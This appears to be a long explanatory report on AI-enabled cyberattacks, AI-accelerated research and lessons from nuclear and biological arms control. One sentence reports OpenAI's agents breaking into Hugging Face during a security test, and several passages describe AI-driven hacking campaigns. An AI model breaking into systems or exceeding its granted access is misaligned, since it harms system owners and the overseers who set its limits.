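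Other countries saw something similar. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but the count doesn't separate those from the rest. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

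The dates of these attacks don't fit well with a link to the ability that Anthropic withheld in April. The rise began about two months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so attackers who relied on open models were at first using weaker ones. Some may have bought access to stronger closed models. Either way, much of the harm seems to have come from cheap models that were good enough, and withholding only the very best model does little to keep attackers from using those.

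The NCSC's description of the attacks supports the same conclusion. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. AI made attacks faster and cheaper to run, and it made attackers more persistent. In the many-actors formula, it raised the number of attempts more than the damage each could do.

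This is reassuring about the most skilled attacks but less so about the overall risk. Many organizations had neglected basic security for years without consequences, partly because attackers had limited time. The NCSC warns that a forgotten password or access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Attacks can also happen without a malicious person behind them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test.

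### What defenders gained

Defenders have also used this ability on a large scale. The head of the NCSC said in early November that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Martin (2026) adds in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the increase in attacks, because attackers were mostly targeting old weaknesses rather than newly found ones.

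October brought so many disclosures of critical flaws that people began to call it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the moment when AI's hacking risks began to materialize. But he also thinks the strain on emergency responders is a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs.

A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of software flaws, so defenders don't have to race attackers to find and fix each one. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. People had rarely written such proofs because they took so much labor. The proof for one operating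 system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

Each proof covers only the property it states. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A proof about a library doesn't help an organization that leaves its access keys exposed, which is the kind of mistake the autumn attackers were looking for. Proofs could greatly favor defenders in the long run, because they can rule out flaws that attackers would otherwise find. In the short run, the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, since automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on.

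Anthropic wrote in April that securing the world's software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. A seven-month head start is enough to repair the most important systems, but not to reach every hospital or small company that runs old software. In October, Anthropic widened defenders' access again by opening a three-tier program that security teams can apply to.

### Whether biology follows

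AI is well suited to hacking because a model can cheaply try an attack thousands of times and see at once whether it worked. Making a pathogen, by contrast, requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill, and a failed attempt may take weeks. AI could therefore spread biological knowledge as quickly as hacking skill without giving people the ability to use that knowledge.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together modeled part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, which was not a significant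 difference.

The result is evidence against the idea that a chatbot could turn anyone into a bioweapon maker in 2025, but it leaves room for a moderate effect. So few people finished that the trial could reliably detect only a large difference. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect if AI had more than tripled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 22%. The group with AI also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who need less help with lab technique and might gain more from good advice.

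The models are also out of date. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI now outperforms PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and at troubleshooting laboratory work. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about bioweapons was enough, partly because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, its newest models outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic therefore had Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model.

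Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. These are a developer's assessments of risk, and only another trial in a real laboratory could show whether the new models would have changed the result for novices.

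If they would, the safeguards of closed models might not hold the ability back for long. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, which found that the open model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in both biology and hacking, and that it refused none of the risky biology tasks. Defenders would also be worse off than in software, because billions of people can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched.

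### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could also shorten the timeline by speeding up research. If AI systems did the research that produces more capable AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, later dangers would arrive sooner.

The most direct measurement is from a September 2026 Anthropic post on the pace of AI development, which estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends on what those models counted as leading. By this estimate, the share doubled more than four times in six months, though it would reach 100% before doubling twice more.

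If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the other 74%, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace, and 90% to make it ten times as fast. This calculation assumes a fixed list of tasks. If Claude mostly does experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, the gain could be larger or smaller, depending on how useful those experiments are.

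Output can also grow much faster than progress. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), citing a company filing, reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, though nobody suggests that research became 45 times faster. Choosing good questions may be one obstacle to faster progress. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts.

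The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects such obstacles to fall soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Before this update, the author who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. If that estimate is too high, or if the gain levels off once AI has taken over the easier work, the forecast could return to later dates just as quickly.

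### What people have observed and what they forecast

The spread of hacking ability has been observed, both by testers who measured the lag between closed and open models and by officials who saw attackers using AI more. It has also been observed that AI does much more of the work at one leading lab than it did at the start of the year, although the exact share is the lab's own estimate. How much this speeds up the field as a whole is still uncertain. The replacement of human researchers is a forecast, and so is the most important link in the argument about misuse, that better AI will enable a small group to kill on a massive scale. The one randomized trial did not find the first step toward this, but it used models that are now more than a year old.

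If the forecast about research is right, abilities could also spread faster. Suppose open developers remain about six months of work behind, as they are now, but AI lets everyone work twice as fast. They would then catch up in three months, and defenders would have half as long to prepare, though this would matter less if AI also sped up their repairs.

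## Nuclear weapons: from a failed plan for joint control to inspected limits

Anthropic's attempt to limit a dangerous ability to trusted users has a precedent. In 1939 a few physicists tried to stop the publication of results that pointed toward an atomic bomb. They failed, but tried again in 1940 and largely succeeded, though by then Germany had a nuclear program.

### Szilard's secret

In 1935, Leo Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. His colleagues thought that a chain reaction would not work and that secrecy was contrary to science. In January 1939, physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible.

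As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard wrote in February to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, that he might send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission work but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

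The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and he had the journal *Physical Review* hold their papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists agreed, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted it would work.

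Joliot refused. He believed in open science and thought bombs were a long way off. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. This looks like the assurance game, with too little confidence that others would cooperate. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the scheme more believable.

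In April the French published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Germany read it and wrote to their government about the possibilities, and Britain began its own research. Columbia released its papers too.

The second attempt came after war broke out in Europe. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee promised authors eventual publication with the original date, so they would not lose credit. By then, physicists were also withholding two important results. One was Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant a reactor could use graphite. The other was a prediction of the element later named plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb.

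German physicists later measured carbon wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart says that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the German program also lacked money and priority, so secrecy doesn't fully explain its failure. Secrecy also failed to hide the work from the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed why, and urged Stalin to build a bomb.

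### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission set out the conditions in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946).

The first condition was that a new international Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, beginning with uranium and thorium. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives. Countries could still run research reactors and some other peaceful projects under license.

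Ownership would also make inspection easier. If only the Authority may operate a dangerous plant, anyone else's is a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether its purpose is peaceful. They would still need free access to every country and surveys of its uranium deposits.

Baruch also wanted swift and certain punishment for violations, with no Security Council veto for the five great powers. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. An earlier American report, by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, had proposed relying on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Removing the veto would have made less difference than it seemed to, because punishing a great power could mean war however the Council voted.

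Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how only once the system of control was working. Baruch wanted the charter to specify the stages of this process, but he gave no dates.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report, describes a treaty under which countries would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six months. Each country would punish violators on its own territory. *Soviet's Proposal* reports that the Dutch delegate objected that earlier bans had failed. Thirty countries had signed a protocol in 1925 against using gas or bacteria in war, yet all the major states had continued research into such weapons.

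The commission endorsed Baruch's principles in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) concludes from this period that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. But most of the countries that voted in favor had no bomb program to give up.

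### Who gives up an advantage first?

The sequencing problem was that each side had an advantage the other wanted it to give up first. The Americans had the bomb, and the Soviets had a closed country in which they could build one unobserved. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own project while American bombs still existed. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not making any.

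A common remedy is for the two sides to take turns making small concessions. If each side divides what it must give up into ten equal parts, whoever goes first risks only a tenth of it at a time. But in 1946 neither side's advantage was easy to divide this way. Once the Soviet Union had shown inspectors where its factories were, or the United States had explained how to build a bomb, neither could take the information back. The last few bombs also mattered most, because a country that secretly kept five would have a monopoly if everyone else had none.

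It isn't clear that a better order would have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, who publicly condemned the plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly. In November 1946 Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection, after an adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak without it. But he had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. The remark about Stalin's bomb suggests that no agreement was possible, but the one about Truman suggests that distrust was at least part of the problem. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

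### The bargain that most countries accepted

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

Part of the explanation is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and received a right to civilian nuclear technology in return. The five that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons but promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The treaty largely avoided the sequencing problem because most countries were giving up weapons they did not yet have, and the nuclear powers had no deadline to disarm.

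The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to make sure nobody diverts material from civilian plants. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls this degree of voluntary international control unprecedented, and says countries accepted it because they took the danger of nuclear war so seriously.

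The safeguards had a large gap because inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program while a member of the treaty. The IAEA has since offered countries an additional, voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Any member may also leave the NPT on three months' notice if it cites extraordinary events. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving, and three years later it tested a bomb. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate.

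It is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves. Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, so the gap between his number and today's doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. American promises to defend West Germany and Japan gave both countries less reason to build a bomb. It also helped that bomb material is hard to make. If bombs could be made from common items such as batteries and glass, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, the IAEA would have had to account for all of those items.

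### Why arms control is rare

The NPT left the great powers free to arm against each other. Both superpowers would have saved a great deal of money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, and each could have let in the other's inspectors to prove that it was complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that such agreements are rare because inspection thorough enough to reassure one side can expose the other to attack.

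In their model, one country could arm in secret and a rival wants to prevent it. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and *τ* the chance that the rival detects a program that has not yet succeeded. The program costs *k*. Having the new weapons is worth *G* more to the country than being caught and punished. If the rival catches the country, or the new weapons come to light, the country loses *S*, its reward for complying. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, it complies if

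[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Inspection has to be closer when a country could arm faster in secret. Suppose *S* is 3, *G* is 5 and *k* is 0.2. If a secret program has a 20% chance of success per period, a detection rate of about 8% is enough to deter it. The rival needs to detect 33% of attempts if the chance of success is 40%, and 83% if it is 60%.

Inspection can also be too thorough, because inspectors may learn where a country's defenses are weak. If they learn enough, the rival does better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. If that point comes at a detection rate of 50%, a deal is possible in the first two cases but not in the third. The model implies that if inspection revealed nothing useful to an attacker, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

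Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programs, but it went on obstructing inspectors. Full inspections would have meant searching Saddam Hussein's palaces and questioning the office that both hid the weapons programs and protected his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed agents on inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if full inspections had not threatened the regime, they would have prevented the 2003 war. That assumes the United States would have settled for disarmament, which is doubtful given its efforts to remove Saddam.

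The argument also helps explain which weapons countries manage to limit. Between the world wars, the great powers capped their large warships, which spies could easily count, but not their armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Similarly, inspectors can check a ban on producing bomb material by visiting a few large plants, but to check a ban on assembling bombs they would need access to many military bases. Baruch's plan was also harder to verify because it allowed no bombs at all. A limit of a hundred needs less checking, because a few hidden bombs matter less.

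*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a tool that makes cheating easier to detect may also make espionage more effective, so better technology does not always help. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* raises the same problem for AI agreements, which might require inspectors in data centers.

### Satellites, then inspectors

Satellites allowed the superpowers to check on each other without letting inspectors in. Talks on freezing their missile forces failed in 1964. By 1972, satellites had become good enough to count missile silos, and the two sides signed SALT I, their first agreement to limit long-range missiles. The agreement capped launchers, which satellites could see. It did not cap the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count, and both sides then fitted their missiles with more warheads.

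Medium-range missiles were harder to monitor because crews could move them by truck at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories either.

In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators asked for permanent access to only one Soviet missile factory. They also devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles made there. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders decided their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed each side to inspect the other's bases and watch it destroy its missiles.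 By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspectors might have missed some violations, but both sides judged that inspections would detect enough of them.

Politics also mattered, because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to end an expensive arms race. The new inspection methods allowed him to act on this goal, but they might have achieved little under a leader who did not share it.

### Luck and design

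None of these agreements fully explains why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Finke notes that Kennedy put the chance of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. During the crisis, American crews, unaware that a Soviet submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. By one officer's account, the submarine's captain ordered the torpedo readied before Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped calm him. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to using the torpedo.

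In September 1983 a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably involve far more missiles, and told his superiors so. He was right, as sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning. The Soviet system had some protection against such errors, since its procedure put a person between the alarm and any decision to launch, and ground radar could check the satellite reports. But if another officer would have passed the warning on as real, it was lucky that Petrov was on duty.

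The absence of nuclear war so far is weak evidence about how large the risk was. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of avoiding one until now would have been 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been 93%. The lower risk therefore makes the absence of war only about twice as likely.

Some agreements reduced the danger of a mistake. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line, and the INF Treaty later removed American missiles that could reach Soviet targets in about ten minutes, which gave Soviet leaders more time to check an alarm. But limiting the number of missiles does not prevent false alarms. Deliberate controls did more to keep the number of nuclear states small and to shrink arsenals than to keep the worst crises from ending in nuclear war.

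### After New START

Most of the limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons are now gone. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. The last agreement on long-range weapons, New START, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and let inspectors count the warheads on selected missiles. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, though the caps stayed in force well after that. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts.

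New START expired in February 2026. According to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the central limits while the two sides negotiated a new framework, and the administration asked for a new kind of arms control that includes China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

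Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no negotiations. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. China had roughly 600 warheads in 2025, while the United States and Russia each had around 4,000 in their military stockpiles.

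The United States, Russia and China can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. Without inspectors, it is much harder to know how many warheads each missile carries, and both the United States and Russia could add warheads to missiles they already have. The Arms Control Association wants all three countries, along with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. A freeze would not require any country to disarm first, but China refuses to negotiate because, it says, its arsenal is smaller than the other two, and a freeze would keep it smaller.

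## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons outright, but its members have never agreed on how to check compliance. Such a ban is harder to check than a limit on missiles, because satellites can count missile silos, while a germ weapons factory can look just like a vaccine factory.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned their use in war. Because the convention's ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may keep a deadly germ to develop a vaccine or another defense against it. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can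 veto action.

### Why states signed anyway

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons program. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, whereas earlier talks had always combined them with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with the United States, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

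The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, and British and American officials doubted that inspecting laboratories would work. Britain and the United States signed because they thought they were giving up little. Germ weapons seemed unreliable in battle, and both countries had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American officials also feared that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help weaker countries. Restraint therefore looked better for the United States whatever the Soviet Union did, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma or the assurance game. A country in that position can sign a treaty without inspections, but the treaty then doesn't protect it from a member that wants the weapons.

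### The Soviet program and the Sverdlovsk accident

At about the same time, the Soviet government decided instead to build a large program around new genetic techniques, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists five military facilities and nearly 50 scientific institutes and production plants. The institutes and plants worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug enterprise. The program violated the convention for nearly two decades.

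In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. Maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). Early reports in an émigré newspaper put the deaths at a thousand or more. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. Wampler and Blanton give at least 68 deaths, which matches the number of names on a list the Russian government used to compensate families. Meselson's team left out three people on that list because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man.

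Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. American intelligence analysts rejected this story because satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring showed signs of a serious accident, including roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site. The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence, but he was not persuaded. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States with a detailed account of 96 cases and 64 deaths, and the next year Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

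He changed his mind after Russia let his team into the city in 1992 and 1993. They interviewed families and worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow zone that ran about four kilometers from the military site to the edge of the city, and livestock had died of anthrax farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on April 2.

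By then, senior scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992 had revealed the scale of the whole program. One of them, Ken Alibek, had been deputy director of Biopreparat. American accusations had understated the problem. In February 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, privately told President George H. W. Bush that the accusations were true, and he said so publicly in May. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident. He had believed that the Soviet authorities scrapped the plant afterward, but they had only moved the work elsewhere.

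The admission came 13 years after the accident, and Russian officials later contradicted it. In 1998 a general in the defense ministry denied that the military site was responsible. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas as saying that Russia may still maintain parts of an offensive program, though nobody outside knows what happens in its military laboratories.

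### Why cheating was so hard to see

Biological weapons work uses the same equipment as medical work. Drug companies need large fermenters, for example, so an inspector learns very little from finding one. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because only a few large plants can make bomb material. Chemical weapons are in between, because their ingredients have commercial uses but come from a limited number of recognizable factories. An undeclared factory of this kind is suspicious in itself, but biological laboratories are too numerous and ordinary for inspectors to draw the same conclusion from an undeclared one.

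Even the accident didn't prove a violation. Some scientists noted that the anthrax could have escaped from defensive research, which the convention allows. When Meselson finally accepted that it had come from the military site, he thought the amount was small enough to leave this possibility open. American experts thought the amount was far larger. Evidence of what the work was for had to come from an insider, Alibek, who said the site had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale.

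Without inspections, the United States also could not prove that it had stopped. Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the Americans were doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), which reports on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the program. The United States had encouraged this belief in the late 1960s with a secret disinformation campaign that falsely implied it had a hidden biological weapons program. The two historians call the campaign "a horrendous mistake".

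This looks like an assurance game that failed because the Soviet Union doubted American restraint. If so, inspections might have prevented much of the Soviet buildup. But Soviet officials who wanted the weapons anyway could have used suspected American cheating as an excuse. Moscow's refusal of inspections counts against the first explanation. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a government that hides its own program will easily believe that its rival is hiding one.

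### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1994 the convention's members set up a group to negotiate a protocol, or supplementary treaty, that would make it easier to check compliance. By 2001 its chairman, Tibor Toth, had reduced a 343-page draft full of disputed passages to a 218-page compromise. The compromise would have required countries to declare certain facilities, and inspectors would have visited some of them at random. Members could also have asked for an investigation of a suspicious site or disease outbreak.

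On July 25, 2001, the United States said it could not accept the draft protocol, even with changes, just after more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had backed it as a basis for agreement. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the American reasons. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would see a random sample of an almost random selection, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Visits could expose trade secrets and details of biological defenses, and a hostile government could use them to make false accusations. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce reliable information.

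Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a huge mistake. They pointed out that the United States had proposed a legally binding system with on-site checks in 1994, and in 1998 had joined 28 other countries in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. They argued that the burden would be light, since a typical developed country would declare only tens of facilities. Above all, they argued that the protocol should be compared with the existing convention, under which declarations were voluntary and often missing, and nobody followed them up.

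The reply about the burden does little to answer the complaint that inspectors would see too little. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, 50 of them do illegal work (about as many as in the Soviet program), and inspectors visit 100 at random. They have about a 39% chance of visiting at least one of the 50. If they recognize illegal work only one time in five, their chance of catching any falls to about 10%. If there is only one illegal site, their chance of visiting it is 1%. A cheater would presumably leave its illegal sites off the list, so routine visits would never reach them.

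The American case against the protocol is weaker when applied to investigations of particular suspicions, because investigators already know where to look. In 1980 American officials knew which city and which military compound they wanted to examine, but they lacked access, and the convention gave them no right to it. The protocol would have created a procedure for investigating outbreaks, and a refusal to cooperate would at least have been informative. In its statement, the United States itself called the ability to examine disease outbreaks important and complained that other countries were trying to restrict it.

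The talks might have failed even with American support. Some delegations wanted to delete the protection for trade secrets. Some wanted exporting countries to dissolve their joint controls on sensitive biological equipment once the protocol took effect, but the United States would not give up those controls.

### Where the talks stand in 2026

In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025) notes that this seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition, and Russia called the idea "brilliant". But *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that no further action had followed by December. Experts disagree about how useful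 AI would be. It could, for example, search public information for hints of a secret program, but Fluegel reports that nobody expects it to solve the problem by itself. An AI system that sees only the equipment would have trouble telling what it is for, as a human inspector does.

A working group that the members created in 2022 has been negotiating ways to strengthen the convention. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates how close the group is to success, because it works by consensus and no country has to stand by the parts already agreed if the whole report fails. In August the American delegation questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing.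 The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a deep dispute over exports, in which some countries want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep the right to refuse it. This is largely the same dispute that members had in 2001.

Even full agreement would not bring inspections soon, because the draft would create one body for scientific advice and another for international cooperation but leave verification to a further working group. The last negotiating session opened on December 7, 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in a message to delegates that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance. An Italian diplomat who had chaired the 2022 conference had warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without a deal.

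Many people feared that biological weapons would become widespread, and CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in preventing this. The treaty gave governments a clear rule and made open programs unacceptable. But many governments had little use for these weapons anyway, so it is hard to know how many governments the treaty held back.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the threat from small groups

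The convention obliges governments to ban biological weapons on their own territory, but a group that wants to kill as many people as possible will ignore the ban. The best-documented example of such a group is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that Bostrom mentions.

Shoko Asahara founded the group in the 1980s and came to preach that the world was about to end. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, more than a thousand of whom lived in its communities, and many followers in Russia. Estimates of its wealth range from several hundred million dollars to over a billion. It recruited science graduates and owned companies that could buy equipment. Its legal status as a religious organization made the police reluctant to investigate it.

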